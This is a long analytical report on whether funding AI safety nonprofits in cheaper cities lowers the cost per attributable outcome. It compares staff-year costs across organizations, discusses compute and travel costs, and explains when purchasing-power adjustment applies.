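# Lower salaries and the cost per attributable outcome of AI safety organizations outside the Bay Area and London

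## The argument for funding AI safety work in cheaper places

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior its developers did not intend. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research and about 500 do other work.

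Independent nonprofits do much of this work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by a contractor who tried to list every organization in the field, sorts them into research, policy and "pipeline" organizations. Research organizations look for ways to test, understand or control AI systems. Policy organizations write proposals and try to get legislators and officials to adopt them. One of these, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was founded by a former US congressman and has 34 employees. Pipeline organizations train programmers, students and occasionally lawyers to work in AI safety. MATS, one of the best known, gives junior researchers a stipend and a mentor, while AI Safety Camp runs part-time research projects online.

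Most of these organizations depend on philanthropic grants. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and its donor page, *Support Us*, lists $22.7 million from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder and gave the field about $409 million in 2025. An organization that depends on grants has no paying customers whose choices would show whether its work is worth the price, so its donors have to judge that themselves.

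The field is also concentrated in a few expensive cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places where most of the talent lives, and *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* describes the research community outside Berkeley and London as scattered. In this report, "hub" means the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where staff, funders and leading AI companies are close to one another. Salaries and rents are high in both, so a donor might get more for the same money elsewhere.

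### How the case arose

The idea is older than most of the organizations. It was a common topic around 2014 among effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time, and whose movement produced much of the early AI safety field. The movement had little funding, so living cheaply was a way to get more done. *Update on the New EA Hub*, a proposal to found a community in a low-cost country, argued that people there could donate more, start-ups could last longer on the same savings, and researchers would have lower expenses. One reader objected that the proposal listed advantages without making a comparison. The proposer largely conceded this and instead made the weaker claim that the movement should have at least one cheap hub, whatever the merits of further expensive ones.

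In 2018 somebody tried it. An effective altruist bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a declining seaside resort in the north of England, for £130,000, and offered free room and board for up to two years to people who would study or work on the movement's problems. The launch plan for this "EA Hotel" contains what may be the earliest worked version of the argument. A resident would cost about £5,700 a year, all meals included. A frugal person in London might get by on £15,000. A donor who supported the Londoner would therefore buy roughly a third as much time, and would get a bad deal unless the Londoner was about four times as productive as the average guest. (The two sums alone give a ratio of 2.6. The plan rounded up, and allowed something for the hours that guests would save on cooking and cleaning.)

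Interest in frugality faded as money came in, and returned after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors, collapsed in 2022. An organiser of AI Safety Camp then complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety had fallen into a habit of ignoring cost-effectiveness and could no longer afford it. The organiser recommended "low cost hubs", specifically a hub in Serbia and the EA Hotel, arguing that it is hard to be a researcher alone and hard to afford a move to London or the Bay Area. A hub elsewhere would let more people in and lower the cost of their salaries. The organiser ranked such hubs below online programmes, in which a small team can serve very large numbers of people, but thought that hubs could absorb more money. The organiser acknowledged that all of this was guesswork, with no calculation behind it.

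### Cheap inputs and cheap results

The two projects that the post picked out show that low input costs, such as cheap desks or low salaries, can be a poor indicator of results.

The Serbian hub, an office in Belgrade, cost about €550 a month with utilities, according to *AI Safety Serbia Hub*, Belgrade AI Safety's funding appeal and later updates. Six people could work there comfortably, which makes about €92 a desk. The organisers hoped to have around five people there at all times, but after ten months one researcher was coming in most days, others had visited for between a week and two months, and the organisers described the space as underused. With one regular occupant, the cost per person is closer to €550 than to €92, which is still very little. Donors, however, want outcomes, something like the researcher who worked there for a few months, applied to MATS and got into the hiring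 process at Timaeus, a research organization. Nobody knows whether that person would have done the same without the office. Austin Chen, who provided the minimum funding, called the office "very good bang-for-the-buck" but was very uncertain whether new hubs are better than consolidating in a few regions. Chen later worried that small grants might keep the office open without it ever attracting enough people to make a shared office valuable.

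The EA Hotel has a longer record, but after seven years it also had not yet measured its cost per outcome. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) puts the cost of hosting people at roughly half that of London or San Francisco and reports 66 grantees so far that year. The appeal lists developing cost-per-outcome figures as work for 2026.

Closing that gap takes a definition. An outcome is a change in the world that an organization aims at, such as a new researcher or a changed rule. A course or a conference is an activity, and so is a report; each matters for the outcomes it leads to. An attributable outcome is the part of an outcome that one organization gets credit for under some stated rule. The simplest such rule discounts for what would have happened anyway, and it gives this formula:

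cost per attributable outcome = (staff-years × full cost per staff-year + other costs) ÷ (recorded outcomes × counterfactual share)

A staff-year is one person working full time for one year. Its full cost includes salary, employer taxes, benefits, office space and administration. The counterfactual share is the fraction of recorded outcomes that would not have happened without the organization. If a programme records ten new researchers and six of them would have entered the field anyway, the share is 0.4 and the programme has four attributable outcomes.

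Moving to a cheaper city is meant to lower the full cost per staff-year, but it may also raise or lower the number of attributable outcomes per staff-year. A team far from the hubs might record fewer outcomes because it knows fewer people, but a larger share of those outcomes might be counterfactual because the people it trains had nowhere else to train.

Linda Linsefors, an AI Safety Camp organiser, has published a similar calculation. The camp's proposed budgets ran from $60,000 to $300,000 a year, it had about 100 participants, and between 5 and 10 percent of them went on to become researchers. That gives five to ten new researchers a year, at $6,000 to $60,000 each. Most of this tenfold range comes from the budget. The calculation doesn't separately account for participants who would have become researchers anyway. If half of the new researchers would have, the cost per additional researcher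 doubles.

These figures are averages, total cost divided by total outcomes. A donor deciding on a grant needs the marginal cost, which is the extra cost divided by the extra attributable outcomes the grant brings about, and this can differ greatly from the average. AI Safety Camp grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to about 130 in its ninth, which two organisers ran. While a programme has spare capacity like this, adding a participant costs much less than the average. Filling an empty desk in Belgrade also costs much less than the average, because the rent is already paid. Marginal cost can also be higher than the average. An extra dollar given to MATS, for example, might achieve little even if its average is good. One commenter on the hotel's appeal pointed out that MATS had recently received a grant of more than $30 million and could not "magically absorb" the money that might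 otherwise go to small start-ups.

### The five premises

Suppose two AI safety teams have five people each. One is in Berkeley, where a staff-year costs $250,000, and the other is in a cheaper city outside the hubs, where a staff-year costs $100,000. The teams therefore spend $1.25 million and $500,000 a year on staff. Assume for now that they have no other costs and produce the same number of equally valuable outcomes with the same counterfactual share. Each outcome then costs two and a half times as much in Berkeley. A donor with $1.25 million could fund either the Berkeley team or two and a half teams in the cheaper city.

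To believe that real organizations resemble this pair, and that donors should act on it, one has to accept five things:

1. A staff-year costs much less outside the hubs.
2. Staff make up most of an organization's cost.
3. Outcomes outside the hubs are as numerous, and as attributable, per staff-year.
4. Each of those outcomes is worth as much.
5. Money is what the field lacks.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that outcomes are cheaper outside the hubs. This conclusion can hold even if some of the premises are not exactly true. With a cost ratio of two and a half, the cheaper team could achieve somewhat fewer or less valuable outcomes and still achieve more per dollar. Premise 5 turns this claim about price into advice. If donors already have more money than they can place well, cheaper outcomes are worth little to them, and they should care more about getting the best outcomes at whatever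 price.

Critics mostly don't dispute that a staff-year costs less in these places. It is easier to doubt that staff dominate the budget, at least for technical research, because computing time costs the same in Belgrade as in Berkeley. Epoch AI's donor list includes $600,000 for its computing budget. The serious disagreement, though, is about output and money.

The liveliest recent exchange about output followed *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* by matthes (2026), who lives in Sheffield and estimates that housing costs three to six times as much in London. The essay argues that people overestimate what they gain from living in a hub, especially after the first few months. The most popular reply, from Zach Stein-Perlman, was that living costs are usually small next to the gains in productivity, information and choice of priorities. This rejects both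 premise 3 and premise 4, since it implies that people in a hub get more done and that their work matters more. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the comment offered no justification. An older version of the objection, in the comments on *Update on the New EA Hub*, does propose a mechanism, which is that such communities take root in cities with ambitious young people and a culture of experimentation, and the same culture makes those cities expensive. On this view, a group that moves somewhere cheap has to build that culture from nothing.

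Austin, another commenter on the matthes essay, offered a toy model in which you can cut your expenses by at most 100 percent but can multiply your earnings or impact by ten, so you should go where you can multiply them. This seems right for a person choosing where to live, who has only one career. It does not apply to a donor with a fixed budget, who can respond to a lower price by paying for more people. For that donor, a staff-year at a tenth of the price is as good as a tenfold rise in output, provided the additional people exist and are good enough to hire. Where they don't, the donor, like the individual, has a fixed supply of talent to put to its best use, and the toy model applies.

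The cost argument therefore depends heavily on its premise about money, which many people in the field reject. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones is holding organizations back. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* remarks in passing that the field is generally not short of money. It argues for more hubs, in cities including Seattle, Los Angeles and Montreal, mainly because mid-career professionals with families often cannot move to the Bay Area and because people in a movement based in one place tend to think alike. These reasons for spreading out AI safety work do not depend on the cost argument.

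A defender of MATS raised the same objection to Linsefors, arguing that training and mentorship limit the supply of new researchers more than money does. Linsefors was not so sure, but answered that if this were true, donors should give more to training programmes. That answer works only if money for training produces mentors as well as more juniors who need them. Linsefors thinks AI Safety Camp does some of this, since it accepts less experienced project leads, who learn by leading. Linsefors also agreed with the defender that MATS makes better use of its money than a fund for independent researchers would, but was "less sure" how MATS compares with funding researchers in places cheaper than the Bay Area and London.

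## How much cheaper a staff-year is, and how much of the budget that affects

A cheaper team can achieve less per staff-year and still be the better buy, but how much less depends on how much cheaper its staff-years are. Advertised salaries are only a rough guide to this because they are not the full cost. A budget that gives both the spending and the staff time it pays for is a better guide. A few AI safety organizations publish one, or publish enough to reconstruct it.

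### The full cost in four organizations

WhiteBox Research trains young people in Manila to do interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. In mid-2024 WhiteBox Research asked donors for $136,240 to pay for 3.75 full-time posts over nine months. Nine months is three quarters of a year, so the sum is:

3.75 posts × 0.75 years = 2.81 staff-years

$136,240 ÷ 2.81 staff-years = about $48,000 per staff-year

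This figure includes the cost of running the training programme as well as pay. A smaller version of the request, $86,400 for 2.75 posts over eight months, works out at about $47,000 per full-time post per year. WhiteBox Research's first request, in 2023, works out at about $52,000. Actual spending may have differed from these requests. WhiteBox later reported spending 71 percent of its first grant, which was about $12,400, on salaries. If that share still held in 2024, a full-time post paid around $34,000 a year, in a city where a furnished one-bedroom flat rented for $250 to $400 a month.

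The cost of a staff-year in Paris is harder to work out. CeSIA, a center that works on AI policy, public awareness, research and training, published a twelve-month budget when it started in 2024. It listed $212,000 for the salaries of six full-time equivalents, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses, which comes to $338,000, or $56,000 per staff-year. The real figure is probably higher, because the $212,000 seems to cover only three and a half of the six posts. The budget marks the other two and a half as already funded, and the center had already raised $150,000, apparently for those posts, which is $60,000 each. The $212,000 comes to about $61,000 each if it covers three and a half posts, but only $35,000 each if it covers all six. With the $150,000 added, the whole budget would be $488,000, and a staff-year would cost about $81,000.

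The best public figures for the Bay Area come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once did technical research and now campaigns to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI's tax filing for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), gives total spending of $6.5 million, or $6.2 million without the $281,000 that it passed on as grants. MIRI had 28 people on its payroll at some point in the year, so it spent about $222,000 per person. A staff-year probably costs more than this, because the headcount includes anyone who worked for only part of the year. Short stays can distort a headcount a lot. According to the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), ten summer fellows each joined that London organization for two months, which makes ten people but fewer than two staff-years. Counting contractors, whom MIRI's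 headcount leaves out, would lower the estimate.

Forethought, which studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, costs even more. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) budgets $4.1 million for 12.93 posts in 2026, or $317,000 a post. Growing to 16.02 posts would take another $1 million, so each added post would cost about as much as the average one. The budget doesn't say where the posts are located, so it can't represent any one city, but it is a useful indication of what a research organization at the expensive end spends.

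| Organization | Place | Money and staff time | Cost per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | not given | $4.1 million, 12.93 posts (2026 budget) | $317,000 |
| MIRI | San Francisco Bay Area | $6.2 million, 28 employees (2024 spending) | $222,000, probably more |
| CeSIA | Paris | $338,000 to $488,000, 6 posts (2024 budget) | $56,000 to $81,000 |
| WhiteBox Research | Manila | $136,240, 3.75 posts for nine months (2024 request) | $48,000 |

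All these figures use market exchange rates, which determine what a donor pays, rather than purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in local prices. A staff-year at MIRI costs about 2.7 times as much as one at CeSIA, on the higher reading of CeSIA's budget, and 4.6 times as much as one at WhiteBox. The gap between the two invented teams, at $250,000 and $100,000, is smaller, at 2.5 times.

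London seems to be somewhat cheaper than the Bay Area. The Safe AI Forum advertised one operations job at $68,750 to $96,082 in the United States or £44,711 to £62,485 in Britain. At $1.33 to the pound, the British scale is about 14 percent lower. Neither scale is specific to the Bay Area or London, but a donor comparing Manila or Paris with London should probably expect smaller savings than one comparing them with Berkeley.

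### The same job in two places

Ratios like 2.7 and 4.6 can mislead because they compare organizations that hire different kinds of people. Renan Araujo, who gave WhiteBox its first grant, described its founders as promising but "quite junior". METR, by contrast, is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and its *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a 2026 advert for a post in Berkeley, offers $286,000 to $503,000. Even the bottom of that range is more than any of the staff named in METR's 2024 tax filing received that year, according to the filing's pay figures as reproduced in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

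The 2024 accounts may well understate what the most sought-after technical staff in the Bay Area cost now. But much of that pay is due to competition from AI companies for the same people and has little to do with Berkeley rents, so there is no reason to think that the same person would work for $34,000 in Manila.

Employers that hire remotely better show how location affects pay for the same job. Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, lets people work from its office or from abroad, and offers $150,000 to $275,000 "depending on experience and location" in its listing on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board*. In its *Research Scientists* advert, Principles of Intelligence offers $100,000 to $250,000, also depending on experience and location, for fully remote posts starting in July 2026. The top of the range is 1.8 times the bottom at Truthful AI and 2.5 times at Principles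 of Intelligence. Experience must account for some of this difference, so the effect of location alone is smaller, and sometimes there may be none. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also runs a shared office in Berkeley, advertised for a *Technical Project Manager* anywhere in the world at $125,000 to $190,000 "depending on experience", without mentioning location, though it has tied pay to location in other adverts.

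These adverts matter even to organizations that would never pay such salaries. A researcher in Manila or Belgrade who is good enough for one of these jobs can earn $100,000 or more without moving. A local organization that pays a third of that has to find people who can't get such a job, would rather work with colleagues in their own city, or care more about its project. There are few such remote jobs, so most people in those cities don't have the choice. Still, the saving is likely to be largest for staff whose other options are local, such as trainers, event organizers and people who know a country's politics, and smallest for experienced technical researchers.

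Employer taxes narrow the gap further in some countries. In 2024 FAR.AI paid about $2 million in wages, according to tax data reprinted by Siviq. Payroll taxes added 8 percent to this and benefits another 5 percent. French employers commonly pay contributions of around 40 percent on a professional's gross salary. At these rates, a salary of $150,000 in California costs the employer about $170,000, and one of $60,000 in Paris costs about $84,000. The California salary is 2.5 times the Paris one but costs the employer only about twice as much.

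Hiring across borders also costs money. According to FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* advert, the organization employs people in the United States and Singapore directly, while people elsewhere work as contractors or through an employer of record. An employer of record is a company that legally employs someone for an organization with no legal presence in the country, and runs the payroll there. Such companies commonly charge several hundred dollars a month per person. A fee of $600 a month comes to $7,200 a year, which would add 15 percent to WhiteBox's cost per staff-year and 3 percent to MIRI's. An organization registered where its staff live doesn't have to pay this fee.

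Not everywhere outside the hubs is cheap. The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, a three-month research programme, advertised a stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars a month on the *Opportunities Board* in 2026. That is around US$46,000 a year, and it covers only living expenses. WhiteBox's total cost per staff-year, including pay, rent and programme costs, was only slightly higher.

### One bootcamp in many countries

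The closest thing to a controlled comparison is ML4Good's series of short residential bootcamps, which prepare people for work in AI safety. ML4Good has run much the same course in many countries, so differences in mission and ambition matter less than they do between MIRI and WhiteBox. Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time staff, told Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp usually has about 20 participants and costs €30,000 on average. The cheapest hosted 20 people for eight days and cost €22,000. One planned for 30 people and attended by 26 cost about €40,000.

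The most expensive bootcamp cost nearly twice as much in total as the cheapest, mostly because it was larger, with 26 participants. Per participant, the cheapest cost €1,100, the average was €1,500 and the most expensive cost about €1,540. The gap per participant between the cheapest and the most expensive, a factor of 1.4, is far smaller than the gaps between whole organizations.

Even that factor may overstate the effect of location. Staff (teachers, teaching assistants, a cook) are the largest expense, and the venue is second. Oliveira said that renting space is very expensive in Britain and that costs are much lower in Brazil and Colombia. But some bootcamps have four assistants and others two, depending on how experienced the assistants are, so a bootcamp can be cheap because it needed only two. Oliveira didn't say where the cheapest one took place.

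Some costs are no lower in a cheap country. ML4Good pays up to €180 towards each participant's travel, or as much as €3,600 for a group of 20. Its two full-time staff were running 12 bootcamps that year, so each bootcamp took about a sixth of a staff-year regardless of location. It is unclear whether the €30,000 includes this staff time. If it doesn't, the difference between a cheap and an expensive bootcamp is an even smaller share of the total cost. The ML4Good figures suggest that running the same programme in a cheaper place saves about a quarter of the average cost, perhaps less.

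### Costs that are the same everywhere

The bootcamps point to the weakness in premise 2, that staff make up most of an organization's cost. The premise seems to hold for organizations that mainly write, campaign or train people. Pay and benefits came to 75 percent of MIRI's spending in 2024, and MIRI (2025) projected about $5.4 million in people costs out of roughly $8 million for 2026. At CeSIA the share is 63 or 74 percent, depending on how one reads the budget. Its line for general expenses, which covers offices, subscriptions, equipment, transport and computing, comes to less than $9,000 a post.

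Technical research is different because much of the budget can go to things other than staff. Wages were about half of METR's $8.2 million in 2024, before payroll taxes and benefits. At FAR.AI, pay and benefits were only 26 percent of $8.6 million, or 32 percent excluding the $1.46 million it passed on as grants. FAR.AI also paid nearly $1 million in miscellaneous fees for services, some of which may have gone to people who worked for it as contractors or through an employer of record. Counting all of those fees as staff costs raises the share from 32 to 45 percent.

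It doesn't follow that the rest of FAR.AI's budget would stay the same in another city. The organization spent $517,000 on premises and $433,000 on meals and catering, much of it presumably for the shared office in Berkeley, and both would be cheaper in Belgrade. What would not get cheaper is the $1.93 million that Siviq lists under information technology, the natural place for the cost of computing. FAR.AI spent another $576,000 on travel. Together, information technology and travel made up 35 percent of its spending apart from grants, or about $114,000 per employee. (The true figure per worker is lower if contractors used the computers and took the flights too.)

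Travel may even cost more for a team outside the hubs, since its members have to fly to meet people whom a Berkeley team can meet locally. Remote organizations also have travel costs. Principles of Intelligence brings its staff together two to four times a year, and FAR.AI's project manager should expect up to one trip a month. Two flights a year at $2,000 each would add 8 percent to the cost of a staff-year at WhiteBox and less than 2 percent at MIRI.

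We can see how computing, AI subscriptions and flights affect the argument by assuming that the two invented teams spend the same amount on them, on top of their staff costs.

| Location-independent costs of each team | Berkeley team | Cheaper team | Cheaper team's cost as a share of Berkeley's |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1.25 million | $500,000 | 0.4 |
| $250,000 | $1.5 million | $750,000 | 0.5 |
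| $1.25 million | $2.5 million | $1.75 million | 0.7 |

The cheaper team saves the donor $750,000 in every row, but this is a smaller share of the budget as other costs rise. If both teams produce the same number of attributable outcomes, the last column is also the break-even ratio, which is how much the cheaper team's outcomes must be worth, relative to the Berkeley team's, for the two teams to be equally cost-effective. With no other costs, the cheaper team can be more cost-effective even if its outcomes are worth less than half as much. With $1.25 million of computing, its outcomes must be worth at least 70 percent as much. A modest difference in the quality of the researchers could then wipe out the advantage, since weaker researchers use the same expensive computing.

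The extra costs per person are $50,000 in the middle row and $250,000 in the bottom row. CeSIA's are well below $50,000, and FAR.AI's, at up to $114,000, are between the two figures.

Some researchers already use far more AI than the bottom row assumes. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days that is about $550,000 a year, more than twice the amount per person in the bottom row. An organization that gave each member of staff a $200-a-month AI subscription would spend $2,400 per person in a year.

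A charity's bill will probably be much closer to the subscription than to OpenAI's figure, at least for now. OpenAI owns the models, so it doesn't pay the list price, and its researchers have little reason to economize. A charity has to pay for its use, although AI companies sometimes give safety researchers free credits, and would have to decide whether the last $1,000 of AI use each day was worth as much as another colleague. People who write policy briefs or run courses also have less use for AI agents than people who train models. But if safety research comes to rely on AI agents as heavily as OpenAI's own research does, salaries will become a smaller part of its cost, and so will any saving from paying lower ones. The case for doing technical research in cheaper cities is therefore probably getting weaker, unless hub salaries rise as fast as spending on AI.

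International aid offers a comparison from outside the field, and the saving there is also fairly modest. *Passing the Buck* (The Share Trust, 2022) estimated that local intermediaries, the organizations in a recipient country that manage donors' money and programmes there, are about a third cheaper than international ones because their salaries and overheads are lower. That would put their cost at just under 0.7 of an international organization's, about the same as in the bottom row of the table. The estimate compares spending on the same programme and doesn't measure results, so an outcome is a third cheaper only if the local organization achieves as much as the international one.

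## When purchasing-power adjustment is right and when it misleads

A salary of $34,000 buys much more in Manila than in Berkeley. Economists correct for such differences in local prices when they compare how rich countries are, but the same correction gives the wrong answer for a donor deciding which team to fund.

### How PPP rates and price levels work

The Singapore Department of Statistics explains purchasing power parity (PPP) with the example of a Big Mac that costs US$5.65 in the United States and S$5.90 in Singapore. The PPP rate for Big Macs is 5.90 ÷ 5.65, or S$1.04 to the US dollar. At a bank, a US dollar buys S$1.37. Dividing the PPP rate by the market rate gives the price level, 1.04 ÷ 1.37 = 0.76, so the burger costs 76 percent as much in Singapore as in the United States. An American who changes US$5.65 at the bank can buy a Big Mac in Singapore and have S$1.84 left.

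A PPP rate for a whole economy works the same way with a much bigger basket. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program* covered 176 economies in its 2021 round. It compared prices for a common list of 651 household goods and services, as well as for construction, machinery and government jobs. Statisticians first average the price ratios within narrow categories. If one kind of rice costs 20 pesos per dollar of its US price and another costs 45, the geometric mean gives a rate of 30 pesos to the dollar for rice. They then weight the categories by spending. Because two countries spend differently, they calculate the rate once with each country's weights and average the two results. Finally, they adjust the rates so that converting pesos to dollars through yen gives the same answer as converting directly.

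Most of the difference in price levels between rich and poor countries comes from services and buildings. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* explains that world markets largely set the prices of traded goods, such as laptops, while the price of a haircut or a flat depends on local wages, which are lower in poorer countries. Economists call this the Penn effect. In an AI safety team's budget, salaries, rent and catering follow local prices, while computing and flights mostly don't.

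### Which places are cheap

| Country | Price level (United States = 100) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 110 | 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 87 | 2024 |
| France | 75 | 2024 |
| Japan | 63 | 2024 |
| Singapore | 60 | 2021 |
| Serbia | 41 | 2021 |
| Philippines | 39 | 2021 |

The 2024 rows are OECD figures from *Comparative price levels* (2026), a table by the Japanese labor research institute JILPT, rescaled so that the United States is 100. The other rows come from the 2021 round of the International Comparison Program.

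Zurich is outside both hubs but expensive. Swiss prices are about 10 percent above the American average and about a quarter above the British one. Consumer prices in Switzerland are 81 percent above the European Union average, second only to Iceland's, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland now second most expensive country*. In Poland they are 27 percent below that average, according to *Household consumption* from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute. The same purchases therefore cost about two and a half times as much in Switzerland as in Poland, so for a donor who wants low costs, which non-hub city a team is in matters more than whether it is in a hub.

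Singapore is a harder case. It looks cheaper than France in the table, but the stipend of the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, which is meant only for living expenses, works out at about US$46,000 a year. This is partly because the price level reflects what residents pay on average across the whole economy. Most Singaporeans live in public housing, often bought with subsidies that foreigners can't get, while a visiting researcher pays market rent. Local staff aren't cheap either. GDP per person was about $99,000 in 2025 at market exchange rates, more than in the United States, and an AI safety organization has to compete with banks and technology companies for engineers. Price levels are a poor guide to the cost of a staff-year, and a donor who can see the team's budget doesn't need them.

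Purchasing-power parities are also national averages. The World Bank encourages countries to collect prices in both rural and urban areas, so the American figure does not represent prices in Berkeley. Regional price indexes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the San Francisco area nearly a fifth above the national average, mainly because of rents. The same British figure applies to Sheffield and London, despite the large difference in housing costs that matthes described. *A Guide to the Compilation of Subnational Purchasing Power Parities (PPPs)* (2022) gives statistical offices a method for measuring such differences, but few countries publish the results regularly.

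### Why a donor's bill needs no adjustment

The two invented teams from earlier each spend $250,000 on computing, subscriptions and flights on top of staff costs. The Berkeley team costs $1.5 million a year and the cheaper team $750,000. This example assumes that prices in the cheaper team's country are half the American level, as they were in Brazil in 2022.

A donor who funds the cheaper team spends $750,000 and has another $750,000 to spend on something else. Adjusting for purchasing power doesn't change that. Dividing $750,000 by 0.5 gives $1.5 million, the same as the other team's cost, but the cheaper team would only cost that much if it had to buy everything at American prices, which it doesn't.

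A more careful version adjusts only the local staff costs and leaves the $250,000 unchanged, which gives $500,000 ÷ 0.5 + $250,000 = $1.25 million. This is roughly what the team would cost if it moved to an average American town and its staff kept their standard of living. The calculation is sensible, but it doesn't answer the donor's question.

The adjusted figure does help explain where the saving comes from. A staff-year costs $250,000 in Berkeley and $100,000 at the cheaper team. At half the price, the Berkeley team's purchases would cost $125,000. Lower prices therefore account for $125,000 of the $150,000 difference, and the other $25,000 comes from staff being able to buy less. This calculation treats the whole cost of a staff-year as local purchases and ignores Berkeley's above-average prices. Allowing for those prices would shrink the $25,000 to about $6,000. A donor who worries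 that some teams cost less because their staff live badly might find this reassuring.

The opposite mistake is to count low prices twice. A fundraiser might point out that salaries in the cheaper city are $100,000 instead of $250,000 and that prices are half as high, then multiply the two ratios and conclude that a dollar does five times as much good. But low prices are a large part of the reason that people there accept the lower salary. Once the donor has paid that salary, low prices don't save the donor anything more.

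The World Bank gives the same advice about money that crosses borders. It designed PPP rates for comparing the size of economies and recommends market exchange rates for comparing flows such as aid, foreign investment and the money that migrants send home. An international grant is such a flow. J-PAL (2010), a research network that compares anti-poverty programmes, adds that the right exchange rate can depend on whether an international donor or a developing country's government is making the decision. A government may care less about what a programme cost elsewhere than about what a copy would cost at home, and price levels can give a first estimate of the cost at home. On 2022 figures, the cook and the venue for a Brazilian bootcamp would cost about 1.6 times as much in Britain. This estimate is rough, because price levels reflect a different mix of goods and services from the one a bootcamp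 buys, and skilled labor in particular can be much cheaper or more expensive than one would expect from the general price level.

People who know charity evaluation from global health may still expect a PPP adjustment, which is appropriate in that field. Suppose a charity gives $1,000 to a family in Kenya, where prices in 2021 were just under 40 percent of the American level. The family can buy what would cost about $2,600 in the United States. The benefit of the gift is the family's own consumption, so its size depends on local prices, but the cost is still $1,000. In AI safety, the benefit is something like a new researcher or a changed rule, and neither becomes more valuable because prices are low where the team works.

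### What local prices say about a salary

Local prices matter to the person who receives the salary. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Price level indices* gives the example of a Mr Müller, who moves from Italy to Switzerland and agrees with his employer to adjust his 5,000-franc salary to Swiss prices. They divide it by the Italian price level and multiply it by the Swiss one. With the OECD's 2024 figures for whole economies, the result is about 8,400 francs. The office recommends an index of household consumption, which suits a salary better because it leaves out goods such as factory machinery.

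The same calculation shows whether a salary is enough to live on. At Philippine prices, $34,000 buys about as much as $87,000 does at average American prices, or $102,000 in the San Francisco area. Manila is probably more expensive than the rest of the Philippines, so the true figures are somewhat lower. Price levels also have limitations as a measure of the cost of living, according to World Bank notes reproduced by Our World in Data. Still, $34,000 looks like a comfortable salary.

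Adjusting for purchasing power helps when someone is choosing between jobs in two cities, but it can't make a low offer competitive with a higher one in the same city. A researcher in Manila with both a local offer and a remote offer of $100,000 would face the same prices with either job, so the remote offer would still be almost three times as large after adjustment.

Purchasing-power adjustment can also help value what volunteers give up. If one volunteer in Zurich and another in Manila each forgo $10,000 of pay to help run a course, the one in Manila gives up nearly three times as much in goods and services. An organization that wants to recognize sacrifice should account for this. If it wants to know the cost of replacing its volunteers, it should use the local wage at the market exchange rate, because that is what it would have to pay.

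### Who should keep the saving

When an organization has staff in several countries, its pay policy determines how employees and donors share the benefit of low prices. If it pays $150,000 in San Francisco and adjusts salaries fully for the cost of living, the same job in Serbia pays about $52,000. The employee can buy the same amount in either place, and the organization saves about $98,000. If it pays $150,000 everywhere, the employee in Serbia gets the whole benefit.

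Equal pay for equal work, taken literally, is incompatible with most of the cost argument. An organization that followed it would pay as much for a researcher in Belgrade as for one in Berkeley, so the first premise, that a staff-year costs much less outside the hubs, would be nearly false for that organization. The principle still has appeal, because two colleagues who do the same work contribute the same amount, and it is awkward to tell one of them that the work is worth a third as much. The usual reply is that the same salary buys different standards of living in different places. One opponent of high charity salaries, who lives in Uganda, suggested that $40,000 might leave a New Yorker with nothing to spare and someone in Nairobi with $30,000 to spare.

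Pay policy also affects where people choose to live. Under full adjustment, someone who could work from anywhere has no financial reason to leave San Francisco, and donors pay for that person's preference to live there, whereas flat pay gives staff a reason to move somewhere cheaper. But sometimes the employer wants staff in an expensive city. One fully remote organization was willing to pay more for fundraisers in cities such as San Francisco, London and Sydney, where it had many donors. It also found more disagreement about cost-of-living adjustments than about anything else in its pay survey.

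Another participant in that discussion proposed that an employer should adjust pay fully when the job requires a particular city, because the employer chose the location. This seems right, but it doesn't cover the most common case in AI safety, where being in the Bay Area helps a researcher collaborate but isn't essential. A partial adjustment is a reasonable compromise in that case. A salary halfway between the two policies would be about $101,000 for the job in Serbia. The employee could buy nearly twice as much as a colleague in San Francisco, and the donor would still save $49,000.

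The disagreement is sharper over pay in Africa. A Kenyan effective altruist argued that organizations should base salaries there on the value of the work, even if the result is far above local rates. The proposer reasoned partly that well-paid Africans share their income with relatives and can invest in local businesses. Better-off relatives had paid for the proposer to attend conferences abroad.

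The opponent in Uganda made several objections. Jobs at international charities are already the best paid in the country, so people compete for them whatever their motives, and some pay bribes to get them. Once the salary is paid, the employer can't ensure that the money will do good. A $70,000 salary might also draw an unusually able person away from local government or from a business that employs many others. And a charity could hire three good people at $20,000 each instead of one at $60,000.

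For an AI safety donor, the point about sharing income is weak. A donor who wants to help poor families can send them cash through a charity such as GiveDirectly instead of through a researcher's salary. The argument for hiring three people for the price of one is much stronger, provided that three suitable people exist and that the lower pay doesn't attract weaker candidates. But the objections to high pay apply only if a local employee has no comparable offers. An experienced machine-learning researcher in Nairobi may well have one, and paying that person far above local rates may be the cost of keeping them.

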